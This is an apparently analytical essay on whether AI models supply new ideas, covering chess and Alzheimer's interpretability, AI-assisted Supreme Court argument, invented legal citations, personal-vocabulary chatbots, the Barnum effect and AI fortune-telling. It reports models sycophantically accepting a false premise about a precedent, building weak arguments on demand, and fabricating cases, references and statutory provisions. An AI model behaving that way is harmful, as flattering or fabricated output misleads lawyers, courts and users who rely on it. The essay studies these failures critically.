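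Goodfire, an AI company listed among the chess study's affiliations, has tried something similar in medicine. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. The company expected the model to rely mainly on chemical marks on the DNA, but found that it relied heavily on fragment length. In a separate group of 25 people, a simple formula based on length alone ranked a patient above a healthy person about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because the group was so small, the plausible range is 56 to 95 percent.

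*From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that this approach explains the model, not the world. The objection is weaker in chess, where anyone can play out AlphaZero's line and see who wins. It is more serious for the blood test, and Goodfire itself warns that fragment length may reflect how the researchers collected their data rather than the disease.

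## Arguments and precedents offered to lawyers

Legal arguments have no answer key like the one AlphaZero provided for chess puzzles. They must rest on real authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions, and they succeed if judges accept them. Lawyers may therefore end up judging a model's suggestion by how persuasive it sounds, which is risky when the model can write persuasively about almost anything.

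### Answers that an advocate had not thought of

Adam Unikowsky, a partner at the law firm Jenner & Block, won *Williams v. Reed*, which he argued before the US Supreme Court in October 2024. His clients wanted to use Section 1983, a federal civil rights law from 1871, to sue Alabama officials over delays to their unemployment benefits. The dispute was about whether a state court could turn them away because they had not first completed the state's administrative process.

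The following July, Unikowsky tested whether an AI system could have argued the case as well. *Automating oral argument* describes how he gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, the written briefs, the key precedents and some tips on addressing the Court. He then asked it the justices' actual questions, leaving out a couple that made no sense after Claude's answers.

He writes that Claude gave "several unusually clever answers, making arguments I didn't think of". He does not say in the post which arguments he meant, and he mostly praises how Claude handled the questions, saying that its answers were clear and responsive, that it used hostile questions to support its main themes, and that it knew the record. In an interview for Law360's *Top Supreme Court Atty Touts AI Version Of Own Argument* (2025), he said he had made mistakes in a few of his own answers and that many of Claude's were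 "as good or better than mine".

*AI in the Courtroom*, an article about the experiment, reports that Claude cited a relevant Supreme Court precedent that none of the briefs had mentioned and gave a crisp answer to a difficult question about the deadline for suing. The precedent is a clear case of surfacing, but it would have been more useful before the briefs were due. Unikowsky warns that bringing up a new case at oral argument typically goes badly. He also argues that invented cases are less of a danger at oral argument because advocates are supposed to stay within the briefs, but this protection disappears once the model goes beyond them.

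Unikowsky had prepared and argued the case, so his report that an argument was new to him is good evidence that it was not obvious. His experiment is weaker evidence of informational uplift, because he compared Claude's answers with those he had given within seconds in front of nine justices. A fairer comparison would be with another experienced advocate who read the same questions without time pressure. The Court had also published the transcript and its decision before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, so both may have been in the model's training data.

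Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and *TikTok v. Garland*, a federal appeals court case. TikTok's side relied on *Lamont*, a precedent about Americans' right to receive speech from abroad, and the government's lawyer was asked why *Lamont* did not settle the matter. The model's first answer included arguments that the lawyer developed only after a judge pressed him. The transcript shows what he said and when, so this comparison does not depend on anyone's memory. It still can't show that the arguments were unfamiliar to him, since he may have been saving them, and this case was also public.

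One question in the same test misstated what the Supreme Court decided in *Holder*, an important precedent on national security. The model accepted the false description and based its answer on it, which Ho and Martin call a clear example of sycophancy.

### Three arguments from an irrelevant amendment

Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment supported his side. The amendment ended Prohibition and has nothing to do with *Williams*. Claude was reluctant to answer until he insisted and told it that this was a direct order. It then argued roughly as follows:

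1. The amendment gives states special authority over alcohol, and others must respect it. Courts must likewise respect the authority of federal law over civil rights.
2. The amendment shows that explicit text can override the usual rules, and Section 1983 explicitly overrides state procedural rules.
3. The amendment reflects a judgment about which institutions are competent to decide something. So does Section 1983, because Congress concluded in 1871 that it could not trust state institutions with these claims.

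Unikowsky calls these arguments clearly better than anything a human lawyer could produce on the spot, and doubts that he could do better in six hours. He may be right, but the arguments are poor. The first would suit the opposing side at least as well, because an amendment that gives power to the states is a more natural reason to respect a state's procedures than to override them. The second rests on a false claim, since the text of Section 1983 does not mention state procedural rules.

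An argument that works equally well for either side is like the vague descriptions behind the Barnum effect. A lawyer can test for this with a variant of the swap control, by asking the model how the other side would use the same authority. If the answer is just as convincing, the authority does not really support either side.

The legal news site Above the Law argues in *You Can Replace Supreme Court Lawyers With AI Now. Honestly, That Tracks* that Claude was right to resist the question, and that its change of mind shows what can happen when a model tries to comply confidently with a ridiculous request. The article also suggests that a human advocate's stumbles are useful to judges, because hesitation over a hard hypothetical can reveal where a case is weak. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, says in *AI in the Courtroom* that a model could misread a commercial statute and still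 sound plausible enough to persuade a judge who does not specialise in the field.

### Justice Kagan's remark

Later in July 2025 Justice Elena Kagan told a conference of judges that Claude had done "an exceptional job" on a very difficult question about the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Above the Law's *Elena Kagan Praises Artificial Intelligence* traces the remark to an earlier post by Unikowsky. Ho and Martin connect it to *Williams v. Reed*, but that case was not about the Confrontation Clause.

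In that 2024 post, he asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyse the Court's opinions in *Smith v. Arizona* and to devise new standards that could replace the "primary purpose test", which courts use to decide whether a statement counts as testimony. He concluded that Claude is "more insightful about the Confrontation Clause than any mortal", as quoted in JikGuard's *Claude wins high praise from a Supreme Court justice* (2025).

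Kagan wrote the majority opinion in *Smith*, so her praise is good evidence that the analysis was competent. But she did not say that it had taught her anything, and no court has used the proposed standards to decide a case.

### Questions predicted for the tariff case

Neal Katyal makes a stronger claim, that an AI system helped him win a Supreme Court case. Katyal, who once represented the US government before the Court as acting solicitor general, argued there against President Trump's tariffs in November 2025. The Court later ruled 6–3 for his side. In a TED talk released in May 2026, he credited a mindfulness coach, an improvisation coach, a meditation coach and a system built by the legal AI company Harvey. According to ABA Journal's *Neal Katyal draws criticism over TED Talk revealing AI use*, the system had learned from 25 years of the justices' questions and opinions.

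Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026) reports that, as evidence, Katyal displayed some of the predicted questions next to excerpts from the transcript and called some of the matches "almost verbatim". According to Ho and Martin, one of these matches was a question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Katyal also said the system had found an "escape route" that would let Chief Justice John Roberts side with him. Harvey says it has no arrangement with Katyal to promote its services and that he owns no stake in the company.

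His critics objected mainly to the credit he took. Several elite law firms had worked on the case, and outside parties had filed dozens of briefs. Daniel Epps, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, said people found it "a little preposterous" that AI and a mindfulness coach had made the key difference. Mitu Gulati of the University of Virginia saw value in predicting the justices' questions, but found it hard to imagine that oral argument had changed anybody's vote, since "everybody reads everything". Xiao Wang, who directs the University of Virginia's Supreme Court clinic, also criticised the talk, but he has used AI for practice arguments and expects more advocates to do so.

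Judging the predictions requires the complete list, dated before the argument. A few close matches mean little without the number of misses. If the system had produced 300 questions, each with a 2 percent chance of closely matching one that a justice asked, six would match on average, and a slide showing only those six could look impressive.

Advocates usually rehearse before colleagues who play the justices and predict their questions, so the system's list would also need to be compared with those colleagues' predictions. The system provided informational uplift only if it predicted questions that the colleagues missed and Katyal then prepared better answers.

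Evaluating the escape route would require checking whether it was already in the briefs or his team's notes, and whether the Court relied on it in its reasoning. Even then, nobody could know how Roberts would have voted without it. A convincing test would need many cases, with advocates randomly assigned to prepare with or without the system, and experienced lawyers grading their answers without knowing who had used the system.

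In a small test, Ho and Martin had a model read the briefs and precedents for an appeal and write questions that the judges might ask. When they showed a conference audience one real question and one generated question, people disagreed about which was which. But the model divided its questions among issues in proportion to their space in the briefs, so an issue that filled half of the briefs got about half of the questions. Judges often use oral argument to ask about what the parties avoided. Like Co-Scientist with its hypotheses about selfish plasmids, the model kept to the framing of the documents it read, but a lawyer preparing for court most needs help with questions outside that framing.

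### Why an invented precedent resembles a discovery

In the best-known failure, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT how a defendant's bankruptcy affects the deadline for suing it. The reply cited cases in perfect legal format, according to the Institute for Justice's *Short Circuit 313 Transcript* (2024), but the cases did not exist. The judge in that lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, remarked that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026), and in 2023 he sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that relied on the cases.

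An American case citation typically consists of two parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, and a court and year. This pattern appears very often in a model's training data, but any particular case may appear only rarely. When a lawyer asks for authority on a point, the model can reliably produce a correctly formatted citation with names and numbers that are likely but may be wrong. It does not look anything up unless its developers have connected it to a database.

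Invented cases appear to fit for a similar reason. The lawyer's question describes the precedent the lawyer wants, and the model can generate a decision to match. Real precedents seldom match so closely, because judges decided them for other people's disputes, so an invented case can seem more apt than any real one. It is also certain to be unfamiliar, since nobody could have read it, and so it appears to have both qualities a lawyer looks for in an overlooked precedent.

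Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 do not exist. The invented references disproportionately credited already prominent scholars. A reader who knows the field will recognise these names and may trust the references more as a result. Gowers faced the same risk when GPT-5 invented a mathematics paper.

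A lawyer can receive an imaginary case from AI without opening a chatbot. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service had cited one. The citation reportedly came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

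### The mistaken citation in Anthropic's own case

Anthropic's lawyers made a different mistake in 2025, while defending the company against music publishers who accused it of misusing song lyrics to train Claude. An expert report by Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, cited an academic article that a lawyer for the publishers said was imaginary.

Dyos (2025), in *Lawyer admits 'embarrassing' mistake after Anthropic's Claude made up a source*, summarises an explanation in a court filing by Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins. By her account, the firm's team found a real article to support Chen's testimony, and she then asked Claude to format the citation. Claude gave the right link, volume, page numbers and year but the wrong title and author, and a manual check missed the error. She called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority".

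If her account is right, the lawyers already had the article and Claude corrupted its description during a clerical task, so Claude had not surfaced the source. The case is mainly a warning about checking. Someone who clicked on the link or looked up the volume and page would have found a real article. Only comparing the title and author with the article itself would have revealed the problem. The opposing side had a strong incentive to look closely, an advantage that law has over most settings in which people use AI.

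### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and other false material from AI systems. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

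The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Part of the decline may only reflect a delay in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390. If they count the same kind of case as the total does, 944 cases date from before 2026. Charlotin had found 712 by the end of December 2025, so he would since have added more than 200 older ones. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

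Charlotin himself thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio uses an earlier total to estimate one documented case for every 41,000 lawsuits filed in the United States since January 2023. It adds that the true number of cases is almost certainly higher because some false citations escape notice. Many of those lawsuits involved no AI, so the ratio is very weak evidence of how often a model's suggestion is false.

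A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that AI errors in legal filings now often take the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). These are harder to detect than citations to nonexistent cases. Charlotin's database labels "fabricated" and "misrepresented" material separately, and a single filing can contain both.

### Trials and error rates

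Court records mostly show failures that somebody caught. Randomized trials can also show how much AI helps, because they include people who worked without it. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or none. The tools were o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, a research product that retrieves legal documents for a model to use.

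Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the students' work. Work done with o1-preview showed deeper analysis but also contained some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI.

Because similar students did the same tasks without the tools, these results are much better evidence of uplift than a single advocate's impression. They do not show how much of the improvement came from unfamiliar arguments, because a student may write a better memo by organising familiar ones well. To measure the contribution of unfamiliar arguments, researchers could ask participants to list their arguments before using the tools, then have graders mark any that appear only afterwards. Both tools are also old by the standards of late 2026.

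Ho and Martin describe a more recent comparison in which contract law professors read answers to common hypothetical cases without knowing who had written them. The professors preferred the AI answers to those of fellow professors about 75 percent of the time. They rated 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40 percent of one professor's answers. Hiding who wrote the answers removes any bias for or against machines, but not the advantage of fluent writing. The professors were also judging finished answers rather than learning from them.

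Research products built for lawyers have a mixed record. A study by Magesh, Ho and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), produced the most quoted figure: leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, even though they retrieved real documents before answering. That figure is too old to describe current products, but newer tests have also found serious mistakes.

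In one of these, Ho and Martin report, Westlaw's tool for surveying laws had to identify every federal crime in the US Code. It found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026 they asked the tool to compare the open meetings laws of ten states:

- For Pennsylvania, it analysed a law on funding municipal pensions.
- For Tennessee, which has an open meetings law, it gave no answer.
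- For Texas, it used parts of the Election Code.

Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, also made mistakes on this task, but its answers were substantially better for at least seven of the ten states. Most of Westlaw's errors here were real laws on the wrong subject, so a lawyer who only checked that the laws existed would have missed the errors.

### Three levels of checking

A lawyer who receives an unfamiliar precedent has to check three things, and each takes more skill than the one before.

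| Question | How to answer it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation and compare every part of it with the record | The case may not support the point |
| Does it say what the model attributes to it? | Read the decision | A later court may have overturned it, or it may carry little weight in this court |
| Is it the best authority? | Check its later history, then search for stronger and contrary cases | The search may have missed something |

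Software can do most of the first-level checking. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. The tool would have exposed the fabricated cases in *Mata* within minutes.

The second level requires reading the case. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong point can pass a check of its later history, and a quick skim may confirm that it comes from a related area of law. Offering "isolationism" in place of "unilateralism" was the same kind of error.

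Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. He corrected it only by deleting the quotation marks, so the filing still described the cases wrongly. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

New rules mostly address whether citations are real and accurate. One amended state court rule, which UNC Law Library quotes, requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can satisfy this requirement with a real, correctly quoted case even if it is far from the best one available.

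Finding the best authority is hardest because it depends on cases the lawyer has not seen. Commercial databases called citators track whether later courts have overturned a decision, but they don't show which argument suits the client. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or needlessly conceded points. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice the last two errors.

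A memo can also quote its sources accurately but miss an important objection if the search behind it was too narrow. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to examine public objections to the repeal of a set of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes it searched a collection of 88,800 comments and wrote a memo with quotations and precise references that readers could verify. When Ho and Martin inspected its working, they found it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search.

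Models can also help at this level if someone designs the search to be exhaustive. In 2010 Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page appendix to a dissent, listing federal offices whose heads the president could remove only for cause. Stanford's RegLab built a system that searches statutes systematically, and Ho and Martin gave it the same task. In less than an hour it found 93 percent of the office heads on his list who had for-cause protection, and at least eight more who plausibly met his criteria.

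One of the additions was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection came from a 2008 law. About a decade after Breyer's dissent, the Supreme Court struck that protection down. The omission was therefore important, and the system found it by doing a search that presumably took Breyer's chambers several days.

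## Terms for one's own experience in personal writing

When someone asks a model for help describing a quarrel, a friendship or a loss, the writer's feeling that a suggested term fits may be the only test the term gets. Often nobody else reads the exchange, and no one has a reason to challenge the term, as a lawyer's opponent has to check whether a precedent is real and relevant.

### What a missing name can cost

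The best-known argument for why such terms matter is in the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly made unwanted physical advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to say why she had left. She had no term for what had happened, so she cited personal reasons, and the authorities turned down her claim. She later met other women with similar experiences, and together they settled on the term "sexual harassment".

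Fricker calls Wood's difficulty *hermeneutical injustice*. As Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) explain in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, it occurs when people misunderstand an experience, or fail to recognise it, because their society has no suitable concept for it. It is an injustice rather than bad luck because dominant groups have had the most influence on shared concepts, so the gaps tend to affect everyone else.

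Wood's case differs from those in mathematics, where another field already had a name for the concept. A model trained on everything published before 1975 could have offered her "flirting" or "a personality clash", the kinds of terms people had then. It might even have put the words "sexual" and "harassment" together. But the women also had to find out that the same thing had happened to many of them, which they did by talking to one another.

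Models are better able to help when the concept exists but the person who needs it does not know it. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, interviewed a woman in Taiwan who had noticed affectionate feelings for other girls in elementary school. She had no words for them until she found lesbian communities online.

### The phrase "social poverty"

One essayist writes that he "landed on" the term "social poverty" with a language model, and he uses the term to describe a structural condition. Sarah Halpern-Meekin, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had already published a book called *Social Poverty* in 2019.

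Her own definitions vary a little. In the podcast episode *Sarah Halpern-Meekin on "Social Poverty"* (2020), she defines social poverty as lacking close, dependable friends or relatives to turn to in times of emotional need. In an interview with ElHage, *5 Questions With Family Studies*, it is *feeling* that one lacks the close relationships one needs. A hermit who is happy alone is in social poverty by the first definition but not by the second. Both definitions are about one person's relationships, whereas the essayist's is about society.

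An essayist can use two ordinary words in a new sense, but he can't choose between that sense and the older one unless he knows both. If the model did not mention the book, he also missed its research. Halpern-Meekin spent a year following couples in Oklahoma City who had signed up for free relationship classes. One expectant father, Mark, told her that he wanted stability. He and his fiancée were living on about $1,000 a month, so she asked whether he meant financial stability. He meant that he wanted the two of them to get along.

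She also distinguishes social poverty from a lack of *social capital*, which is how useful a person's contacts are, for example in getting a job referral or a loan. That distinction would help anyone writing about isolation work out what they object to. As with Alon's proof about cliques, a writer can get the idea from one prompt but may need another to learn who had it first.

### Recognition and learning

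In *Why talking to LLMs has improved my thinking*, the programmer Philip O'Toole writes that models often put into words things he has long understood but could not write down clearly, and that this feels "more like recognition" than learning. He says programmers know that a design is wrong before they can say why. Once a model has written the idea down, he can test it, refine it or throw it away. He now also tries to state his thoughts precisely when he is not using a model.

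If the writer already knew the idea and only the wording was new, the wording can still be useful, but the evidence needed is different. Showing that someone learned a concept requires showing that they could not use it before, while a claim that they recognised it is better supported if they were already acting on it. For example, a programmer could point to project records showing that they had rejected three designs with the same flaw before anyone named it.

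Recognition and learning can feel the same, though. O'Toole describes asking about something he believes without being sure why, and getting back a series of reasons it may be true. He may have sensed those reasons all along, or they may be new arguments for a belief he would like to keep. A fluent case for a false belief could produce the same feeling of recognition. One check is to ask the model why the belief might be wrong and see whether those reasons feel familiar too.

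Programmers also have a better way to check the model's explanations. If the explanation for a bad design is that two parts depend on each other, O'Toole can separate them and see whether the bugs stop. Someone who recognises themselves in the statement "I have always been an outsider in my family" cannot run a similar experiment.

In a case between these two, people have known a term for years without thinking that it described them. A dictionary cannot help them, because they already know the definition. The model adds the claim that the term applies to them, which could be very useful but is based on only a few messages.

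### A chatbot for LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan

Chen and colleagues built a chatbot, Queerbot, to help people find and apply concepts of this kind. Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, but LGBTQ+ people there still face much hostility on social media. The researchers first interviewed 10 of them about it. Eight said that when a post upset them, they usually looked through the comments for someone who had answered it. An asexual participant said supportive comments were almost impossible to find outside their own circles.

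Eight people, two of them from the interviews, then helped design the chatbot in workshops. Before replying, the chatbot searches a collection that includes gender theory, articles by local LGBTQ+ writers, and books, films and online groups that participants recommended. It passes the relevant material to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, together with a list of statements about the user, which the user can see and correct. Depending on the mode users choose, the chatbot asks them questions about themselves, comforts them, explains an issue or drafts replies to a hostile post.

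Eleven new participants tried the chatbot in five group sessions. One was discussing an unpleasant encounter when the chatbot brought up "misogyny", a word the participant had not used. The participant said it was "like giving me a topic or an issue to explore". The participant probably already knew the word but had not applied it to the encounter, since the term is well known in these communities and an earlier interviewee had used "misogynistic" herself.

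Other participants valued different things:

- Some preferred the chatbot's longer descriptions of them to labels, which they found too narrow.
- One was reassured to learn that somebody else had already taken the path he wanted to take.
- Another wanted to use it to find gaps in her arguments before other people did.

One of them, however, found the chatbot's comfort "a little hollow compared to real people". Another said it was unrealistic to expect someone who is still questioning their identity to fact-check a chatbot. Some wanted the chatbot to tell them when a hostile post was not worth answering.

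The study had no comparison group, such as people using an ordinary chatbot, a search engine or a plain list of the same books and communities, so it cannot measure informational uplift. The list alone might have provided much of the benefit. In three of the four tasks, participants also discussed posts the researchers had selected, so the sessions were more about interpreting other people's remarks than describing their own lives.

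Chen and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "fosters hermeneutical autonomy", meaning people's ability to use the concepts they need to describe their experience. In the sessions, participants liked the chatbot and could explain why. The researchers could have tested whether this ability had grown by asking people to describe an experience before using the chatbot and again some weeks later without it.

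In one task, participants did more than give impressions. They read the chatbot's statements about them, marked the accurate ones and deleted the wrong ones. This can catch false statements, but participants would still keep a statement that is true of nearly everyone.

### Labels made for other people

Kay and colleagues worry that a model may lack the concepts to understand some people's experiences and will misrepresent them as a result. They call this "generative hermeneutical ignorance". It follows from how models learn, because the groups that write most online have the most influence on which terms a model treats as likely. A model may therefore use a common term that roughly fits instead of one that only a small community uses.

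Suppose a woman in Taipei has not told her parents about her girlfriend. English-language advice would call her "closeted", which suggests that she is hiding and that things will improve once she stops. Chen and colleagues write that research on technology for queer people has favoured such "out-and-proud" Western models, although in many places people's lives depend on privacy and on obligations to family. They mention another concept, *reciprocal filial piety*, in which parents and children care for one another and the children can still make their own choices. This concept would lead her to ask what she and her parents owe each other, rather than when she will tell them. If an AI model offers only "closeted", she may well find it apt because she has nothing to compare it with.

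Clinical terms raise the same problem. Kay and colleagues cite an argument that software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids settles what concepts such as "addiction" mean without any human involvement. A chatbot could similarly relabel a diarist's grief as depression, or treat their lack of interest in sex as a disorder when they might prefer the word "asexual". Even a correct diagnosis may not be the best description of what someone is going through.

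The wrong term can be worse than none, because a writer who has accepted a poor term may stop looking for a better one, while a writer without a term at least knows that something is missing. Kay and colleagues mention a related distinction by the philosopher José Medina, between groups that society does not see and groups that it sees but misunderstands.

### One description for 39 students

All the participants and essayists described so far judged whether a term fit by how it felt. The classic evidence against trusting that feeling is Forer's (1949) experiment in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. He warned that descriptions of personality can have "universal validity", and compared them to saying that an animal has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so does not distinguish one from another.

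Forer gave a personality test to his introductory psychology class, which had 39 students according to a psychology blog at Colby College. A week later he gave each student a personality description. Dickson and Kelly, in their review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, report that the descriptions were identical and that he had taken most of the statements from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated the accuracy from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average was 4.3, with nobody giving less than 2 and only five giving less than 4.

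The students were right in a sense, since most people are sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, and a description that mentions both is accurate. DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes* quotes Forer's view that people differ in their combination of traits, "each of which can be found in everyone, but in varying degrees". His students recognized themselves in the description without being able to tell that it fit their classmates equally well.

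The feeling that a description fits is therefore weak evidence that it is specific to the person. In Forer's class, 34 of 39 students, or 87 percent, gave the generic description at least a 4. If we assume that 95 percent of people would rate a description that highly when it really was written about them, a high rating multiplies the odds that a description is specific by 95/87, or about 1.09. That would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 52 percent.

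### Good news and bad news

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, looked for a similar effect in predictions that people believed came from AI. Their 238 participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with imaginary money. The researchers then showed each of them three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology.

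In fact, the researchers had written the predictions in advance, with ChatGPT supplying variations. A random half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. In Lee's examples, the prediction has the same wording for all three sources but follows a different opening for each, such as one about the Moon approaching Saturn or one about the "digital echo" of the person's actions.

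Participants rated how valid each prediction seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Comparison | Estimated difference in rated validity |
|---|---|
| Negative prediction instead of positive | 1.19 points lower |
| Astrology instead of AI | 0.66 points lower |
| Personality psychology instead of AI | No clear difference |

Whether the news was good mattered more than its supposed source, and it mattered about equally for all three sources. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe those from the other two sources. More analytical thinkers were not significantly less likely to believe the AI predictions.

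Lee's (2024) master's thesis on the same experiment, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, reports that participants rated positive predictions 36 percent more valid and 42 percent more personalised than negative ones. Neither kind was personalised, so the second figure is a very direct measure of how much better a prediction seems to fit when it is flattering.

Flattery may not be the whole explanation, however. Nobody could check the predictions, which concerned long-term returns, although Lee calls them "demonstrably false". They were fictitious in that they did not depend on the participant, and some may have been right by luck. If most people had just played the game fairly carefully, they had reason to reject the claim that they were impulsive, and a claim that seems wrong will also seem less personal. Comparing the ratings with how each person played would help to separate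 good judgement from a liking for good news.

The experiment also used fixed texts, while a chatbot responds to what the writer has told it. Using those details can make its descriptions more accurate than a horoscope, but it can also make a vague claim look specific. A reply might mention the writer's sister, the unanswered message and the missed birthday, and then add "you tend to give more than you receive", which most people would accept after a quarrel. Removing the details the writer supplied shows how much the model contributed.

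### Asking again until the answer pleases

Fortune-telling with AI has become popular in China and shows what can happen when people judge answers by how they feel. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had tried it and collected 1,842 posts and comments from online communities. People asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek or specialised apps to interpret tarot cards, birth charts or photographs of their palms.

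A 52-year-old business manager said that when he doesn't like a result, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." Others consulted the AI after making a decision, for reassurance that it was right. Many knew they were doing this, including one who wanted peace of mind rather than an accurate answer. People facing major decisions were generally cautious. The study examined how people use these tools and did not examine whether the predictions came true.

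If a user keeps asking for new readings until one pleases them, the fact that it pleases them is little evidence that it fits. If each reading independently has a 30 percent chance of pleasing the user, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, even if none of the readings has anything to do with them.

Writers can do the same thing by asking a model to rephrase a passage. This is harmless while the meaning stays fixed, because the writer can compare each version with what they meant. But the versions often differ in meaning. One may describe the writer as hurt, another as jealous and a third as "protecting their boundaries". A writer who keeps the version that sounds best may be choosing the kindest explanation rather than the clearest sentence.

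*Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of AI fortune-telling on Chinese social media, attributes the predictions' apparent accuracy largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice whatever supports their beliefs. It adds that users are more likely to post about an astonishingly accurate prediction than about a dull or mistaken one. A similar selection probably affects which essays get written about models finding words for people's experiences. O'Toole may be entirely right about his own experience, but few people write essays about a model suggesting terms that didn't fit.

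### Author, subject and judge

Whether a term fits is harder to test in personal writing than in mathematics, chess or law, because the person who judges the term also had the experience and wrote the description of it. The model has only the writer's account, so a term can match the account and still misdescribe what happened. For example, if a man describes a quarrel but leaves out his own insult, the model may suggest that his friend is "emotionally unavailable". He will probably agree, since the suggestion is based on his own description.

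People's judgements about themselves have value because they draw on evidence that nobody else has, and disbelieving them can be an injustice too. Kay and colleagues give the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about discoloured, foul-smelling tap water before investigators found alarming levels of lead. Carmita Wood also knew that something was wrong before anyone had a name for it.

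A more useful response is to divide a term into claims that need different evidence. "Social poverty", for example, can involve at least three:

1. The writer has nobody to turn to in a crisis. They can try to list the people they would call, and a friend or relative could confirm or dispute the list.
2. The writer feels the lack of close relationships. Only they can report this, and there is usually little reason to doubt them.
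3. The cause lies in how society works. This requires data about many people, and no amount of reflection on one life can supply it.

A writer can be right about the second claim and then be just as confident in the third, for which they have almost no evidence.

A term may also comfort someone without accurately describing their situation, and that comfort has its own value. Halpern-Meekin became interested in relationship classes because a large randomised trial had found that classes for unmarried couples made little difference overall to their relationships, yet the couples she met were extremely enthusiastic. She concluded that they valued being welcomed and treated with respect, which the evaluators had not measured. A term may help in a similar way, by making someone feel less alone.

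Labels can also change the people who adopt them. Someone who accepts that they are "conflict-averse" may notice more of the arguments they avoid, or may avoid more of them, and either way the term will seem to fit better a year later. Lee's thesis proposes an experiment on this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, testing whether predictions about people's investing change how they invest.

People who keep a diary can partly check whether a term suggested by a model fits them, because the term cannot have influenced entries they wrote before the suggestion. They could ask a friend to read those entries and mark the ones that show the pattern the term describes. Mixing in entries from a stranger's diary would make this a simple swap control. If the friend finds the pattern just as often in the stranger's entries, the term probably describes most people who keep diaries.

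## Naming a medical condition from its symptoms

When people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, the answer depends on their own description, just as it does when they ask about a quarrel. In medicine, though, a doctor or a laboratory can often check the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The trial tested whether users get the name of a condition from a model that is able to produce it.

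### Ten invented patients and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on what care each patient needed. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each scenario suggested, without knowing the intended answers. Any condition on their combined list counted as relevant. In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

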